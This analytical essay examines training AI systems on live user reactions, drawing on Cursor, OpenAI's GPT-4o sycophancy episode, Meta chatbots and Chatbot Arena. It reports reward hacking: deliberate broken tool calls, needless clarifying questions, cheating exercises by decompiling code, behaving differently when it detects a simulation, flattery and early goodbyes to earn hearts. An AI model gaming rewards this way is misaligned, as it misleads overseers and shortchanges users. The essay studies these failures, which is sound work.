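Developers can train an AI product on its users' unpaid reactions, such as accepting a suggestion, deleting some code or pressing a thumbs-up button. These reactions are so cheap and plentiful that a company can run far more rounds of fresh labels (arrangement C) than a labelling project can. Evidence from these systems is harder to use, though, because companies decide what to publish and outsiders can't rerun the training.

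Live reactions also introduce a new source of error, the program that turns each reaction into a number for training. If this program, called the reward logic, contains a mistake, a model can earn rewards for responses that nobody approved of, even if no reward model is involved.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

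In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward $J$ rises fastest:

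$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. This is close to the NES attack on an image, except that the random variations come from the model's own suggestions instead of added noise.

The formula requires suggestions from the current model, so each update makes the existing data outdated. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects their reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor can run a dozen or more a day.

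The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones. That is an improvement, since bad suggestions are distracting. Jackson and colleagues mention no exploits, but they don't report whether the accepted code was correct.

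### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out instructions by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining it on user reactions as often as every five hours, which allows more than thirty updates a week, compared with one in Anthropic's project with crowdworkers. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Users usually react within an hour of an edit.

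The company checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

Training also produced two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads files or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

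An example with invented numbers shows why broken calls were advantageous. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets neither reward nor penalty because the example is discarded before training. Discarded examples can't be reinforced directly, but each failed attempt makes proper attempts less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other responses, presumably including broken calls. DPO can similarly shift probability to answers that nobody compared.

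The second exploit was asking too many questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

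Both mainly exploit the reward logic. The first didn't require anyone to approve of a broken tool call. A user who saw one would probably have been annoyed, but the code discarded that evidence. Users' judgment may have played a small part in the second, since a sensible-sounding question is unlikely to draw a complaint, but the main cause was a reward that penalised bad edits and not missing ones. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which makes sense there because the programmer hasn't asked for anything.

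More feedback can correct a reward-model exploit, but it wouldn't have corrected either problem here because it would have passed through the same faulty code. Cursor had to rewrite the rules to count broken calls as failures and change the reward for edits.

### Do live users make cheating easier to detect?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live reactions increases the risk of such exploits, since a model can take advantage of any flaw in how the company collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users have work to do and are "less forgiving", so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report".

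DeepMind made much the same argument about people correcting a robot. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that users can report only what they notice. An edit with a hidden security flaw can remain in the code for as long as a sound one, and Cursor's measure would count both as successes. Someone who reviews many edits a day may well check each one less carefully than the students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues, and even those students missed many errors.

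Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. The company caught the excess questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that users found the broken tool calls either.

Developers can also monitor simulated training, as Cursor does. Composer 2 learned mainly from simulated coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The developers noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more inventive cheating. In one type of exercise, the model had to rebuild features deleted from a working program, and it once recovered the outline of a deleted function by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor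 found both tricks with its monitoring tools, without help from customers.

A separate advantage of live data is that tricks that depend on an artificial setting don't work on real customers. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulated one.

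Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This might help, as hindsight helped the simulated shoppers, because a working program is harder to fake than a promising start. But a larger piece of work also gives users more to check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved users' judgment much more directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

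The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update it describes added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates their effects, so the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this hasn't been proven.

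OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons:

- **Offline evaluations** generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it.
- **Expert testers** did have doubts. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive reactions from users and released it.

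The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal this exploit because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had rewarded some of the same reactions. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of evaluation in a small research project, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

It isn't entirely clear whether the thumbs data was a fixed batch or part of a loop. OpenAI explains that during reinforcement learning the model writes new answers and reward signals score them. ChatGPT users don't see those answers, so they can't rate them directly. The company presumably fitted a reward model to stored reactions, which would make a single update an example of arrangement B. Successive updates may also have formed a slow loop, because users' reactions to one version could inform the next, and OpenAI had released five major updates since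 May 2024.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether thumbs data was new to this update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents it as a normal part of training, which fits a slow loop. The later account calls it an additional signal in this update. If the later account is right, the sycophancy appeared in the first update to use the signal and didn't require repeated rounds of thumbs data. Either way, a full cycle probably took weeks or months, compared with five hours for Composer and the rapid rounds in simulated thumbs-up training.

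OpenAI's discovery of the problem gives some support to the idea that live users help with repairs. The company watched usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also thanked everyone who had "spoken up". Users' written complaints can evidently reveal a fault that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to create, although here the complaints came after OpenAI had released the model to the whole public.

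OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The focus on long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it will help less with bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

### An exploit learned from a fixed batch of hearts

A test at Meta shows more directly that a model can learn an exploit from live reactions without a fast feedback loop. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to a million stored examples. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to the reward model's predictions, and tested them on randomly assigned users, using at least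 a million prompts per version.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained model tried to end conversations early. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version sometimes answered unclear messages with one goodbye after another.

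This looks more like an exploit of the reward model than of the users. Users probably gave hearts because of how the conversation had gone, but the reward model treated the farewell as the cause. Still, users did give 28% more hearts to the most heavily trained version, perhaps mainly because it was more cheerful. The increase was greatest in role-playing, relationship support and casual company. But the score from a separate reward model for helpfulness, a rough measure of quality, fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Training on a single batch of reactions was enough to produce these changes.

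Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the answers themselves. The rise in hearts would have given them no reason to look.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed case from that year, describes a slower loop with both paid raters and live users. It covers fifteen versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The raters compared possible replies in recent conversations, and the developers fitted reward models to the raters' choices. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions in about nine months and ran a week-long A/B test on each.

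In the A/B test, version 12 lowered engagement by 2.9% among people who used the characters and hardly changed the share of people who used them. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, whereas the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

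Here live users exposed a reward-model exploit, much as Cursor's argument predicts. The developers then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and changed their data and annotation instructions to reduce the emojis. The next three versions increased engagement again.

The project also measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. A model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in that batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. When annotators held their own conversations with the characters, its accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Training on each new batch restored much of the accuracy. The theory of coverage predicts such a decline in a frozen reward model, but changes in the prompts and the product may also have contributed.

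Nie and colleagues decided not to use thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward. Users saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to ask too few questions, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many. Whether a live system overuses or neglects the same behaviour can depend on how the developers turn reactions into rewards. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the developers connected this with the GPT-4o episode.

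Some habits can grow without any reward. In one experiment, the developers removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating earlier replies in the conversation. In a live system, previous versions of the model wrote those replies, so a habit can pass from one version to the next even if no rater likes it.

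Meta caught the problem with version 12 because it judged success mainly by engagement. If a version had kept people talking by flattering them, Meta would have counted it as an improvement by the same measure.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also exploit people's votes without training on them. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from unnamed models and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn their votes into scores. A developer can submit several private versions and release the one that scores highest.

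Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, detected the practice by collecting random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

This is adaptive selection against human voters, because their replies determine which model the developer keeps. There is one round of adaptivity if the developer tests every version at once and only picks the winner, and more if the results also guide the design of the next versions.

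The winner's lead comes partly from a real difference in how much voters like the models and partly from luck, since each score is based on a limited number of votes. If the random error in a score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 identical models will score about $1.5\sigma$ too high on average, and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$. The margins of error that Singh and colleagues report suggest a $\sigma$ of around 10 points, so picking the best of 27 identical models would add about 20 points to the winner's score, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%.

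Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of one model on the site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others between them. Their simulations are less useful because the gain depends on how widely they assume the versions vary. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

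Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes much of this. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit private models if there is capacity. It also points out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Its better reply is that the benefit is small and temporary. By its analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

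New votes remove the luck but not a preference that voters share, so if a version won by impressing people with confident mistakes, later visitors will tend to confirm its lead. Simon Willison, a software developer, made a related objection to Arena's first response, which stressed that the site publishes only the released model's score. He argued that letting companies hide the losing versions' scores encourages them to game the system.

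It is unclear how often voters reward bad answers. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It also described a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. But Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in making free votes look unreliable. Disagreement with a vote also doesn't always mean the voter was fooled.

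### The missing comparison with fixed data

A/B tests usually compare a new model with the previous one, which doesn't separate the effect of adaptive questioning from that of extra training. Two published tests come closer to comparing fixed and fresh data. In one, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The newer prompts increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%. This shows the value of up-to-date conversations, but the test varied only the prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of fresh human judgments.

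The other test involves a video-recommendation system. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training it on a reward model's scores with training it on users' actual responses. Watch time rose by 0.537% with the reward model and 0.610% with live responses. Training on live responses also did slightly better on time spent in the app and videos viewed. The comparison is uneven because the developers could sample new recommendations for only 1% of users when they used the reward model. All three measures track engagement, so the gains could mean that people saw better videos or just that they found it harder to stop watching.

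In a more informative test, Cursor could leave one version of Composer unchanged for a week, collect user reactions to it, and train a new model on that fixed batch. A second model would learn from the same number of reactions but update every five hours. Both would need the same reward logic and a similar KL divergence from the starting model. Experienced programmers would then look for hidden bugs in the edits users had kept.

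Without such a control, we can't tell whether the five-hour loop made Composer's exploits more likely. A model trained on a fixed batch might also have learned to make broken tool calls, since the same rule would have discarded them. We also can't infer much from the number of incidents that companies report, because frequent updates may produce more exploits but may also lead developers to monitor their models more closely and find exploits that a slower project would miss. Exploits that please users and pass the company's tests are the least likely to appear in these reports.
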